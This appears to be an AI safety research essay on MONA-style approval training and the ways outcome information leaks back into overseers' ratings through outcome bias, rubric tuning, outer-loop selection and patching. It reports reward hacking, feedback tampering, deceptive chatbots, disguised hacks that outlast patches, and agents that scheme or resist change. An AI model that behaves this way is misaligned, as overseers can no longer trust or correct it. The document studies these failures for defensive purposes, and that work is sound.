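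A MONA agent searches for actions that its overseer will rate highly, rather than actions that raise few alarms. This is safer as long as the alarm record doesn't influence the overseer's judgement. The more the overseer relies on that record, the more similar the two searches become. The overseer also sees only the proposal the agent chose and may not know how many others it considered, whereas someone who has tried ten things by hand at least knows how they found the one that worked.

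### The price of ignoring results

Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* gives some support to Christiano's second premise, that overseers lose too much by ignoring past success. The essay examines a method closely related to MONA that Byrnes learned about from the writer Holden Karnofsky. An agent thinks in isolation and then proposes a step, such as sending an email. Now and then, auditors freeze the agent before it carries out the step and rate how reasonable the proposal looks. The method is meant to stop a drift in which an agent does something slightly manipulative, nobody notices, the task goes better as a result, and training reinforces the manipulation. Over time the agent becomes bolder and more skilful at it. To prevent this, no training signal may pass through a sequence in which the agent acts in the world and the consequences play out.

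An auditor who remembers outcomes can pass that information to the agent even when the training software follows this rule. Suppose the auditor rates a proposal on Monday, the agent carries it out on Tuesday, and on Friday the auditor hears that it went well. The next week, the auditor gives a similar proposal a higher rating. The software has followed the rule both times, since it used only ratings of steps that nobody had yet carried out, but the second rating reflects the result of Tuesday's action. The drift can then resume by selection, even if the agent has no incentive to influence what the auditor learns.

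Byrnes also explains why auditors would be so tempted to rely on results. An agent designing an aeroplane might propose asking a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. The proposal may be excellent, but an auditor who hasn't followed the project can't tell. Building the aeroplane isn't the agent's own goal, so the auditor must be able to pick out the one useful proposal from thousands that look much like it. Byrnes thinks such an audit could be nearly as much work as redoing the project up to that point.

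Proposals to gather information are especially hard to judge. An agent might say it is unsure about a laser safety rule and ask to buy the official standard for $225. The auditor can check whether they would be unsure themselves, but the agent may already know the answer and have learned that such requests earn good ratings.

Auditors who lack the context to judge a proposal can rely on past results instead, which takes less effort than learning the context. An auditor who remembers that two emails to suppliers prevented expensive redesigns can approve the next one without studying metallurgy. But the auditor may also start to approve pointless emails to suppliers, and the agent will then learn to propose more of them.

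Byrnes suspects that without some way around these problems, an AI trained like this might never get anything significant done. He bases this on his expectations about a future kind of AI that learns more like a human brain, and warns that his conclusions may not apply to language models. The language models trained by Farquhar and colleagues improved under MONA, but their tasks had only two steps, so the overseer had very little context to miss. The gridworld task was longer, but the researchers computed approval from a policy that already behaved as intended. We can't tell from the essay or those experiments how much useful work an overseer without memory could supervise in a months-long project.

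### How a known result changes a judgement

So far, the overseer has drawn reasonable conclusions from the results they saw. People also let results influence them when there is nothing to learn. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) distinguish this from two good reasons to consider an outcome when judging a decision. The outcome may reveal something about what the decision-maker knew, and it may improve the judge's estimate of the odds in similar cases. Someone who doesn't know how many cards in a deck are red can learn about it by drawing a few. If they already know the deck is ordinary and they put each card back, they learn nothing more about the odds from another draw.

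To isolate the bias, Baron and Hershey gave participants all the relevant information the decision-maker had. In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that keeps him from working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. In some versions the operation succeeds, and in others the man dies. Participants rated the quality of the thinking behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite decision inexcusable).

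Twenty students rated 15 medical cases of this kind. Decisions that ended well got ratings 0.70 points higher on average than matching decisions that ended badly. Students rated the successful case higher in 44 per cent of the matched pairs and the failed case higher in 9 per cent. Many students said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so the experiment may have understated the effect.

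*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people. Each person saw only one ending, which this time said only that the operation had succeeded or failed. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. An experiment in *The limits of the foreign language effect on decision-making* found smaller gaps of about 0.4 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. The direction of the effect therefore seems reliable, but its size varies between studies.

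Telling overseers to disregard results may not stop results from affecting their ratings. Aiyer and colleagues asked participants whether an outcome should count when judging a decision, and 44 said that it probably or definitely should not. These participants still gave an average rating of 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure, though the group is small, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Most of the others thought that outcomes should count, which suggests that many overseers would openly use results unless told not to.

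An overseer's explanations may not reveal the influence of outcomes either. Participants briefly justified their ratings, and only 16.5 per cent of these justifications fell into the outcomes category. A developer who checked such comments for leakage would have missed most of it.

Outcome bias might look like mere noise, since it rewards good luck and punishes bad luck. But training responds to averages. If raters know the result, and an action appears to succeed with probability $p$, its average rating is

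$$\bar r = r_{\text{fail}} + (r_{\text{success}} - r_{\text{fail}})\,p$$

With the figures from Aiyer and colleagues, this comes to about $0.68 + 1.10p$. Suppose raters consider two actions equally well reasoned, but one appears to succeed half the time and the other always appears to succeed because it disables a check. The first would average 1.23 and the second 1.78. Over thousands of ratings, the bias acts like a reward for apparent success, even if each overseer sincerely tries to judge the reasoning. The numbers would be different for software agents than for heart surgery, but any consistent preference for successful outcomes would have this effect.

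The experiments measure how people judge a decision whose result they already know, so they apply most directly to overseers who see the next state, or the end of the task, before they rate a step. Aiyer and colleagues found one hint that the bias also carries over to the next decision. Participants who read about a successful operation were slightly more inclined to think that most people in that situation would choose to operate, with an average of 4.04 out of 5 compared with 3.78. Aiyer and colleagues also cite research showing that basketball coaches were more likely to change their strategy after a loss, even one so narrow that it carried little information.

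People who know how something turned out also tend to overestimate how likely it seemed beforehand, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Baron and Hershey ruled this out as the main explanation for outcome bias by stating the odds in the story. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, treat the two biases as independent effects. If so, making overseers write down their forecasts in advance would correct their memory of the odds, but they might still think less of a decision that turned out badly. Aiyer and colleagues mention a more promising approach from another study, in which reminding people of a decision-maker's intentions before they gave their ratings reduced outcome bias.

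### When hindsight gives better approval

Overseers who ignore consequences are also vulnerable, because an agent can influence what they expect. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that this makes judging in advance more dangerous than judging afterwards. They studied chatbots that give shopping advice. Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which bases the reward on people's ratings of the answers. If customers rate the advice before their purchase arrives, the chatbot can earn a high rating by raising false hopes.

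Liang and colleagues express the difference with two averages:

$$\overrightarrow{V} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(z)}\big[EU(s, z)\big] \qquad\qquad \overleftarrow{V} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\big[EU(s, z)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world, such as whether a television really has an 8K screen, and $z$ is the customer's state of mind after the conversation. $EU(s, z)$ is how well things will go for the customer from then on, on average. The foresight value, on the left, uses the customer's own beliefs $b(z)$, which the chatbot has just influenced. The hindsight value, on the right, uses the beliefs $P$ of a separate world model that isn't given the conversation. With the hindsight value, the chatbot can still affect what the customer does, but it gains nothing by misleading them about the screen. This holds even if the world model is inaccurate, because the chatbot's words don't cause its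 errors.

Their method is called Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. In the shopping version, the chatbot knows the features and prices of three products and the customer doesn't. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, plays the customer. It chooses a product or none, learns from a simulation how the choice turned out, and only then compares the quality of the advice. The researchers also trained chatbots on judgements given before the customer learned the result. As that training went on, simulated customers became more satisfied with the conversation while the real value of their choices fell below zero. One of these chatbots claimed that two products had 8K screens when none of the three did, while the chatbot trained with hindsight told the customer the truth.

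The researchers then tested both kinds of chatbot with 200 people. Participants received a requirement, asked the chatbot for information, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. The researchers scored true utility as 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement, and otherwise as the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid.

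| | Trained on judgements before the result | Trained on judgements after the result |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People were about equally happy with both chatbots until they learned what they had bought. Those who used the chatbot trained on early judgements would have done better, on average, to buy nothing. These results are strong evidence that approval given before the result is known can reward deception. However, a language model supplied all the feedback during training and people only tested the finished chatbots, so this isn't direct evidence about human overseers with hindsight.

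In their paper on MONA, Farquhar and colleagues reply that false promises of this kind are a single-step reward hack, while they are concerned with multi-step hacks, which can return when overseers judge with hindsight. They give their loan experiment with the frozen decision-maker as an example. For future systems with superhuman abilities, they expect that it will be safer to keep judging actions in advance and to address single-step hacks in other ways, such as giving overseers better tools for checking an agent's claims.

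In both experiments, a model in training writes a text, a second, fixed model reads it and makes a decision, and the result of that decision determines the writer's reward. This teaches the writer to produce whatever text leads the reader to a decision with a good result. In the shop, this means telling the truth about screens, because a good result is a product that meets the customer's needs. In the loan task, it means slanting the summary by nationality, because the recorded results favour Welsh applicants. Hindsight made the shopping chatbot honest largely because the researchers measured something close to what customers wanted and the chatbot could not tamper with the measurement.

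This narrows the disagreement to whether an agent can more easily corrupt an overseer's expectations or the results the overseer will see. A chatbot can easily mislead a customer about a screen but can't change the screen. An agent with access to the detector in Christiano's story can make every week look quiet. An overseer who waits for those results will be more convinced than one who judged the proposal in advance.

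The shopping task also leaves out luck, since a television either has the required screen or doesn't. If customers were choosing heart surgery instead, some patients would die even though an honest adviser had recommended a sensible operation, and their families would rate the adviser. Baron and Hershey's results suggest that the families would give a lower rating because of the death, even if they knew the advice had been sound.

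## Developers who adjust approval to raise success metrics

Developers usually learn how a task ended, even if the overseers never do. They also have to choose the overseer's instructions, and an obvious way to choose is to train agents on several versions and keep the version whose agent does best. This creates an outer loop, a selection process that runs outside the training of any single agent.

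Suppose a team working on the test-writing task drafts 16 versions of a rubric, the list of criteria that the rater applies to each set of tests. The team uses MONA to train an agent on each version, measures how often each agent's programs pass that agent's own tests, and keeps the version with the highest pass rate. One version happens to favour short, simple tests. The agent trained on it writes trivial tests that almost any program passes, so the team keeps that version.

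The rater never saw a program, and no training run credited a test with the reward that came after it, so Theorem 3.1 holds in all 16 runs. But the developers picked the rubric that teaches the first half of the hack because the second half raised the pass rate. They may believe they have only found better wording. They could make this mistake without looking at any programs, just by comparing 16 averages on a chart.

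How much harm the loop does depends on the metric. If the team had ranked the rubrics using good tests held back from training, the version that favours simple tests would have done badly. But Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA for tasks where nobody has such a reliable check. In their own language-model experiments, they chose training settings that worked for both methods but did not tune them towards a specific quantity. That leaves much less room for selection than choosing among 16 rubrics.

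### Tuning the horizon and the step size

A team can also tune how far ahead an agent looks. Farquhar and colleagues describe a variant of MONA that adds up rewards over the next few steps and relies on approval for everything after that. In the camera gridworld, agents with longer horizons were more likely to block the camera and score twice. Each box earns 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01, so blocking the camera nearly doubles the measured reward. A team that picked the horizon by measured reward would pick one long enough for the agent to block the camera.

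A poor approval signal adds to this pressure. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, they could find a horizon that gave strong performance without hacking, but they knew what the hack looked like. Someone who saw only the score would have no reason to stop at that horizon.

The size of each step raises a similar problem. Lindner told Filan that developers should choose the largest step in which the model can't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan they can't recover from. He would find that size by thinking through possible threats and testing how well the overseer can evaluate steps of different lengths. A success metric measures neither the threats nor the overseer's ability, and it will tend to be higher with larger steps because an agent with more room to act can find better strategies.

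Such a loop can arise naturally, as Lindner's suggestion for studying approval shows. He doubted that a project dedicated to comparing approval signals would work well, and preferred to start with a task where researchers really want the best possible agent. Looking for the best way to apply MONA to that task would lead them to try different kinds of approval. This would probably give more realistic evidence than the existing two-step tasks. But the researchers would be selecting approval signals by results, so they would need a measure of agent quality that a hack can't raise.

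### Forty bits of selection

The outer loop uses very little information compared with training directly on results. A bit is the information in one answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking one rubric out of 16 takes four bits, so doing this in each of ten rounds passes on at most

$$10 \times \log_2 16 = 40 \text{ bits.}$$

A million episodes scored as pass or fail can carry up to a million bits, 25,000 times as many as the 40 bits. Some of those 40 bits will also be noise. In the loan task, an agent that ignores nationality averages at most 0.4. If a team tested 16 equally good agents of this kind on 200 applications each, the best would score about 0.51 by luck.

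With a limit of 40 bits, the loop can't specify an arbitrary plan of 50 moves in a grid with four directions. Each move takes two bits, so 40 bits would cover only 20 moves. An agent has to work out the details from the approval it receives.

For the same reason, the limit is a poor measure of harm. Choosing between a rubric that favours simple tests and one that doesn't takes a single bit, but that choice can enable a whole class of hacks because it affects every problem the agent works on. The agent then learns the details in training, such as which trivial test to write for a sorting problem or a counting problem, over as many episodes as the developers can run.

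It is more useful to ask how common the loophole is among the rubrics a team might write. If a share $p$ of those rubrics have the loophole and the team tries $n$ of them, the chance that at least one has it is $1-(1-p)^n$. The table covers the case where a rubric with the loophole always gets the best score and the team keeps the loophole once it has found it.

| Share of rubrics with the loophole | One rubric, no selection | Best of 16 | Best of 16, ten rounds |
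|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 14.8% |
| 1 in 20 | 5% | 56.0% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 5 | 20% | 97.2% | over 99.9% |

Picking the best of 16 can make a defect at most 16 times as likely. This limit gives some protection against very rare defects, at least for a few rounds, but almost none against the kind a sensible person might write by accident. A slight preference for simple tests seems closer to the second kind.

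The calculation also assumes that results affect only which rubric wins. If a developer reads the failed attempts and then rewrites the rubric, the new wording can carry much more information. Even at one bit per character, a 2,000-character rubric could hold 2,000 bits. To stay within the limit, the team would have to write each new set of rubrics knowing only which ones had won before.

### Selecting among short-sighted learners

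Krueger and colleagues automated an outer loop to test whether selection can restore the foresight that a training rule leaves out. They kept each learner's own training short-sighted and used population-based training, which trains many learners at once. After a fixed interval, this method replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent and makes random changes to settings such as the learning rate.

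In one of their tests, a learner must predict two random numbers that both average zero. The best prediction is zero for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other number will be exactly zero on the next turn. Predicting above 0.5 adds at least 0.25 to the average squared error now but makes a smaller error possible later. A learner trained only on its current error should not do this.

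Their other test is the cooperate-or-defect game that also misled Q-learning. An agent gets 0 per turn if it always cooperates and −1/2 if it always defects.

Learners often chose the option whose benefit came later when they were in large populations with the outer loop, but almost never did without the loop. The researchers tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners, and the behaviour was more common in larger populations and with shorter intervals between rounds of copying. They plot these rates but don't print the figures. A larger population is more likely to contain an unusual learner that does well by cooperating, which copying then spreads.

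In the game, the outer loop ranked agents only by their reward on the last turn before copying. Adding up rewards was therefore not necessary for the effect. Krueger and colleagues explain this with five agents that all cooperate, with copying after every turn:

1. One agent switches to defecting and earns 1/2 while the others earn 0. The outer loop copies its policy to a second agent.
2. The second agent now earns 1/2, because it had cooperated on the turn before. The first earns −1/2 and receives a copy of the second agent's policy, which is also to defect.
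3. By the rewards of the game, both defectors now earn −1/2. The cooperators' 0 is the best score, so the outer loop starts to copy cooperation instead.

A reward from a single turn already includes the effect of the previous choice. Similarly, a pass rate reflects both the program and how easy the tests were.

The researchers ran two more experiments to separate possible causes. In one, they replaced copying with an algorithm that maximized the total reward over several turns, and agents cooperated only if the total covered more than one turn. This confirms that an outer loop can optimize over more turns than the training inside it. In the other, the Q-learning experiment, correlated choices misled agents without any outer loop. This failure is less robust than it appeared from the first five runs. It occurred in 10 of 30 runs, and only when the researchers gave the agent an artificial memory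 of defecting and started the game as though it had just cooperated. Without this setup, the agents always learned to defect. In the runs that failed, the agents were still cooperating after 50,000 turns.

These experiments select among agents and copy what the agents have learned. A team that selects among rubrics and trains a new agent each time has a weaker outer loop, because what the old agent learned carries over only through the rubric. The experiments are therefore better evidence that selection can undo short-sighted training than of how often it would do so in rubric tuning.

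### Swapping learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues also proposed a remedy called context swapping. Several learners train in separate copies of the environment, and on every turn each learner moves to the next copy. A learner that cooperates leaves the benefit to the next learner to arrive. This helps a competitor in the ranking, so the outer loop should no longer favour cooperation.

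Swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten learners with copying after every turn, where agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. Swapping also prevented the Q-learning failure in every run.

It did not work in a simulated news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Reading about a topic increased readers' interest in it, and readers who disliked what they saw used the service less. Twenty recommenders competed on how accurately they predicted clicks. The outer loop made them more accurate, but it also changed readers' interests and drove away some types of reader faster than ordinary training did. Recommenders in the outer loop changed their readers more than the others did only once accuracy exceeded 60 per cent, and changed them less at lower accuracy.

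Swapping had no significant effect on how fast or how far the readers changed when the outer loop was running, and it mostly made learning harder when the loop was off. The researchers believe swapping doesn't suit this task because the copies of the service diverge, and a recommender that fits one set of readers may not fit the next.

A version of context swapping might help with the 16 rubrics. The team could score each agent's programs on tests written by an agent trained on a different rubric. A rubric that favours trivial tests would then raise another rubric's score, while its own agent's useless programs would be scored on proper tests. This would fail if most rubrics had the same loophole. It would also be hard to apply to human overseers or customers, who change over time as the simulated readers did.

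Later work has discussed the idea but has not settled how large the effect is in modern systems. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, describes a deliberately unrealistic case in *Scheming AIs* (2023). Developers have 1,000 agents play 100 games of StarCraft each and keep the agent that does best in the final game. An agent that used the first 99 games to prepare for the last could be chosen even if it lost all 99. Choosing one agent from 1,000 takes only about ten bits of information.

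*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* applies the cooperation game to language models. It tests whether a model will give up reward now to get more later, not whether an outer loop teaches it to. *Survival is the Only Reward* (2026) comes closer to studying repeated training. It reports signs that agents fine-tuned over many cycles began to put more effort into gathering information without being rewarded for exploring, and attributes this to selection for behaviour that helps after the next update. This explanation is plausible, but gathering information can also help within a single cycle, so the observation doesn't isolate the effect as the simpler tests do.

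### Patching after a hack

Developers also revise approval when they find an agent misbehaving, which Farquhar and colleagues call patching. This is outcome leakage too, since someone observes what an agent did and changes the approval that later agents receive. But a patch has the opposite aim, which is to lower the approval of actions that had scored too well.

Several recent methods for training language models adjust approval by revising rubrics. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes how Shao and colleagues add negative rules to their DR Tulu system as they detect new hacks during training. *CARE* (2026) says the natural remedy is to update rubrics as hacks emerge, and compares this to collecting new human feedback to update a reward model. These research methods revise rubrics to stop hacks and improve answers. They don't show how often companies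 also revise rubrics to raise a product's success rate.

Approval signals have many flaws for developers to fix. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models on medical and scientific rubrics and had two AI judges grade their answers, the one used in training and a stronger one. Both scores rose at first and then diverged, as the models learned to satisfy the training judge without writing better answers. A developer who tracked only the training judge's scores would have missed the problem.

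A stronger judge doesn't solve the problem if the rubric is incomplete. In a medical experiment from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), leading AI models judged answers from a model before and after training. They preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when they didn't. A team choosing by rubric score would therefore have picked the model that the same kind of judge usually considered worse without the rubric.

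Patches work best on hacks that are easy to see. Suppose a system has 50 obvious hacks and 50 disguised ones, and after each round testers remove 90 per cent of the obvious hacks but only 10 per cent of the disguised ones. After the first round, 5 obvious hacks and 45 disguised ones remain.

| Round | Hacks the testers catch | Obvious hacks left | Disguised hacks left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5 | 45 |
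| 2 | 9 | 0.5 | 40.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.05 | 36.45 |

Patching has removed almost two thirds of the hacks, which is valuable if each does limited damage. But nearly all the remaining hacks are disguised, and the number the testers catch has fallen by 91 per cent, so the system looks much safer than it is. The example is also optimistic because it assumes agents find no new hacks. An agent that still earns reward by hacking may find a disguised version of a hack developers have just removed.

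Farquhar and colleagues similarly recommend that developers of current systems try better monitoring and detection before resorting to MONA, and they think developers can probably find and patch hacks before these cause catastrophic harm. They make an exception where developers care greatly about a safety property, can't accept even a low rate of disguised failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. They also expect patching to become less reliable with more capable agents, which might spread across too many computers for patches to reach or resist being changed.

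Patching becomes tuning if developers keep only the patches that preserve the success rate. In the test-writing task, a rule that asks for varied tests would lower the pass rate, because useless programs would start to fail. A team that reverses every patch that lowers the pass rate would remove this rule and keep patches that achieve nothing. If a hack was raising the score, a successful patch should usually lower the score, unless the agent finds an equally good honest strategy.

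Some changes to rubrics don't depend on the agent's results. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random part of the rubric at every training step, so that the model never has a fixed set of criteria to exploit. Removing 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria worked best. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before reinforcement learning starts. Both methods can only help with loopholes present when training begins, so developers may still need to patch what they discover later.

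### Why teams would keep tuning

Companies are most likely to compare training methods by observed reward, which puts approval training at a disadvantage because MONA should earn less of it than ordinary RL almost by definition. In the loan task, a manager would see a score of about 0.4 for the MONA agents and close to 1 for the ordinary RL agents. A team told to close that gap could make real progress only by letting nationality influence loan decisions again.

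Outside such an experiment, nobody knows how high the success rate can go without hacks. If another system has a higher success rate, part of the gap might come from hacks it is using, and part from the overseer's failure to recognize good ideas. Loosening approval would recover both parts, and developers could not tell from the success rate how much of the gain came from hacks.

Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because they consider the current risks too limited to justify the possible loss of performance. They developed the method early so that it would be available for much more capable systems. When the work appeared, Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who previously worked at OpenAI, asked why companies weren't already using MONA if it worked. He thought it seemed a very scalable way to train agents that operate computers. Shah replied that it was tricky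 for him to speculate about this in public as a company employee, but that he didn't think any AI company was so competent that its failure to adopt an idea showed the idea was bad. He added that there was little serious reward hacking at the time, so developers probably wouldn't want to accept MONA's drawbacks.

The hacking reported in the 2026 rubric studies has weakened that last reason. But most of that hacking seems to occur within a single answer, where MONA does not prevent it. The comparison would change only if a company had evidence that multi-step hacks were harming it, and such hacks are hard to see in the metrics it already collects.

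Lindner told Filan that short-sighted training saves some computation and can help an agent discover good first steps, but he thought that collecting approval would probably cost more than this saves. He also said that the team had hoped to produce highly realistic demonstrations but hadn't managed to. Without them, a developer has little evidence to justify a lower success rate to a manager.

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organization Ought argue that this kind of pressure is general. They contrast systems built from steps that people understand and supervise with systems optimized on final results. A developer can start with sensible components, measure the whole system's performance, and adjust the components to improve it. Measured performance nearly always rises, but the components gradually lose their meaning. In the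 test-writing task, a rubric that once described good tests would come to describe tests that lead to a high pass rate, perhaps under the same heading.

Stuhlmüller and Byun call outcome-based optimization an attractor, a state that systems tend to move towards and are then hard to move out of. They point to computer vision and language processing, where systems trained end to end replaced more structured ones and did much better on standard benchmarks. They also thought DeepMind and OpenAI had better tools for training on results than for collecting feedback on process, and that both companies tended to favour outcome-based approaches even where these worked worse.

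They think process supervision might also be an attractor if the system defends its own structure. One component could propose changing another to improve the results, and an evaluator would reject the change if the altered component no longer had a clear role of its own. They admit that this attractor looks much narrower. It protects only individual systems, and it requires a fairly sharp line between components with and without a clear role.

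A reader of the Ought essay asked why anyone maintaining a system would install such an evaluator when under strong pressure to improve results. The reader thought economics gave modular systems a better reason to survive. A robotics company could train one network to turn camera images directly into movements, but it might be cheaper to connect a general control network to a general vision network whose cost is shared among many customers. This could keep the components separate, but it gives no one a reason to leave an approval rubric unchanged. A rubric is easy to change, and a company that buys a standard one can still adjust it to its own metrics.

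Another reader of Ought's essay questioned whether resisting the pressure is the best use of human effort. People can supervise only so much, so they might do better to specify the desired outcome more precisely than to build and maintain complicated processes. This argument is strong where better measurement is possible. With good held-out tests, tuning the 16 rubrics would have helped. The argument is much weaker where people can't tell a good outcome from one that merely looks good, which is where approval training is supposed to be useful.

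Ought didn't think the separation had to be perfect. It expected things to go well if most systems were largely process-based when AI transforms society, with small amounts of optimization on results. In one of its examples, a search engine assesses trustworthiness step by step but uses readers' ratings to fit a tiny neural network that weighs the results. In another, a business adviser uses predicted long-term metrics only to choose between actions that already look similarly good to a person.

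The business adviser limits which decisions the metric can affect, whereas a cap on bits limits only how much information gets through. Choosing between options by predicted profit can do little harm if a person has carefully checked every option, but if several look good only because the person has missed something, this selection may consistently favor the one with the hidden hack. A small amount of optimization on results is therefore safest where the overseer's judgement is reliable, which is also where developers have the least reason to tune approval.

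## Ways to keep outcomes out of approval, and what each costs

Outcomes can influence approval through training data, an overseer's memory or a developer's choice of settings. Most safeguards block one of these routes and leave another open. They also discard some accurate information about what works, which may make the agent less capable.

### Freezing the approval signal

The simplest safeguard is to fix the approval signal before the first round and never change it. If a frozen model supplies the signal, no later result can raise or lower its approval of any action. A person's judgment can't be frozen this way, so the safeguard works only for approval models and written scoring rules.

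A frozen approval signal keeps any outcome information it already contains. An approval model that has learned from pass rates to favour copying the test file will favour it in every round. Developers can also bring outcomes back in by freezing 16 signals, training an agent on each and keeping the one with the best score. And an agent can learn to influence a frozen model, as the loan agents did through the tone of their summaries.

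Freezing also preserves the overseer's mistakes. In the earlier example with three actions, a frozen signal would leave the agent producing polished but mostly wrong work forever. One update on results fixed this, but the next led the agent to hack. Freezing is the better choice there only if the developers can't stop after one update, and their metric gives them no reason to stop.

A frozen approval signal becomes outdated as the agent improves. Suppose an ambitious plan is worth 1 if the agent finishes it and 0 otherwise, while a modest plan is always worth 0.5. If the first agent could finish the ambitious plan 20 per cent of the time, an accurate overseer would give that plan's first step an approval of 0.2, and the agent would learn to choose the modest plan. A later agent that could finish the ambitious plan 80 per cent of the time would still get only 0.2 for starting it, so it would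 keep choosing the modest plan and lose an average of 0.3 per task.

### Judges who never see the results

Developers can keep approval up to date as the agent changes, without using results, by collecting new judgements each round from overseers who never learn how the tasks ended. The overseers see the situation and the proposed action, but not the final score or any complaints. Chatbot training often comes fairly close to this already, because raters typically judge one reply at a time. This is harder for long tasks, because an overseer often needs to see the results of earlier steps to judge later ones.

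This safeguard keeps results out of the training labels. It also keeps them out of the overseers' memories if the overseers work apart from anyone who sees how tasks end. It does not stop developers from tuning the overseers' instructions.

Blind overseers can still pass on results if developers use results to decide whose judgement counts. Suppose an action is borderline, so any given overseer approves it with a probability of 60 per cent. When the result contradicts the first overseer's judgement, because an approved action failed or a rejected one succeeded, the developers ask another blind overseer and keep the second opinion. If the action succeeds with probability $p$, the final approval rate is

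$$0.6\,\big[p + 0.6(1-p)\big] + 0.4 \times 0.6\,p = 0.36 + 0.48p$$

The approval rate ends up at 36 per cent for an action that always fails and 84 per cent for one that always appears to succeed. Although no overseer saw a result, the developers' quality control has turned approval into a measure of success. Randomly choosing which cases get a second opinion would prevent this.

The main drawbacks are extra labour and lost experience, because developers have to replace overseers who have learned too much about results, and the replacements know less about the work. Overseers who never see results also have no easy way to discover a mistake they all share.

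### Lessons that someone can explain

A less strict rule would let overseers learn from results only when they can explain why something works. Christiano remarks that people who make sophisticated decisions understand why those decisions work, which suggests a rule like this. Someone who notices a pattern in the results could write down a possible reason for it. An overseer who hasn't seen the results would then decide whether that reason justifies the action by itself. If it does, the lesson goes into the guidance.

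The rule should block the compressed ransomware, as long as overseers know only that attempts with compressed files earned more. But an overseer might accept "compressed files send faster" as a reason, which is true and has nothing to do with the scanner. People who already know that something works may also be quick to find a reason for it. Farquhar and colleagues let the agent supply reasons too, by explaining its action before the overseer rates it, but they warn that this can make single-step reward hacking more likely.

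How much the rule helps depends on how well overseers can tell good reasons from bad ones. Suppose results suggest 100 lessons, of which 80 are sound and 20 depend on hacks. If overseers find an acceptable reason for 60 per cent of the sound lessons and 25 per cent of the hacks, they admit 48 sound lessons and 5 hacks. The share of hacks falls from 20 to about 9 per cent, but overseers also exclude 32 sound lessons. If they find an acceptable reason for half of the hacks, the share falls only to about 17 per cent.

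Overseers could do better by requiring each reason to predict something new. If a security measure produces quiet weeks because it protects the network, it should also stop a harmless test attack from the overseers. If the measure blinds the detector, the attack will get through without an alarm.

The rule excludes anything that works for reasons nobody can find, which Christiano thought was too much to lose. However, it excludes less than ignoring results altogether would. Experts came to understand AlphaGo's 37th move after the game, so an overseer following the rule could have learned to approve moves like it.

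### Results from people and trusted agents

A developer can also train the approval model on outcomes that the agent did not produce, for example on how often human programmers succeed after each kind of first step. If the programmers never edit the automatic checker, the data contain no cases where editing it leads to full marks, so the three-step hack from earlier can't spread one step per round. Approval also doesn't build on the previous agent's returns, because the approval model keeps learning from the same people.

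People take shortcuts too, and if their work passes anyway, the approval model will learn to favour the shortcuts. The model also has to extrapolate to situations that only an AI agent would get into. If people finish tasks that the agent started, the agent can nudge them towards a hack. The safeguard takes a lot of human time, and it undervalues any first step that only a more capable agent could build on.

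Uesato and colleagues used a trusted source of this kind in their apple-collecting experiments. Their comparison agent learned from the true rewards, and its estimates of future reward also supplied the approval signal for the approval-trained agents. The signal contained outcome information, but from outcomes that no agent could have falsified. Developers outside a simulation may not have a tamper-proof copy of the task on which to train such an agent.

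The researchers also tried leaving approval out and having agents copy a demonstrator's actions. When the agents could not corrupt the feedback, copying worked well, earning an average reward of 14.0 compared with 14.8 for the trusted agent. But copying treats every action as equally important, whereas an overseer can approve of all the options almost equally at an unimportant step and save strong judgements for the steps that matter.

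### Decoupled approval

Uesato and colleagues designed decoupled approval to prevent tampering, in which an agent corrupts its own feedback. In ordinary approval training, the agent receives feedback on the action it takes. If that action changes the reading, for example by moving the blocks that store it, the agent never gets an accurate reading for that action. Decoupled approval asks about a separately chosen action:

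1. In situation $s$, the agent draws an action $a$ from its policy and carries it out.
2. It independently draws another action $k$, called the query, from the same policy.
3. The overseer judges how good $k$ would be in situation $s$. The agent receives this judgement along with any corruption that $a$ has caused.
4. Training adjusts the probability of $k$ according to the reading.

Suppose an agent is equally likely to act honestly or to tamper. The overseer's true approval is 1 for the honest action and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to the next reading.

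| Query | Reading if the agent acts honestly | Reading if the agent tampers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The honest action | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| Tampering | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Under ordinary approval training, the queried action is always the action taken, so the honest action receives 1 and tampering receives 10. If the queried action is instead drawn independently of the action taken, tampering raises the average approval of both actions by 5, so the honest action keeps its true lead of 1.

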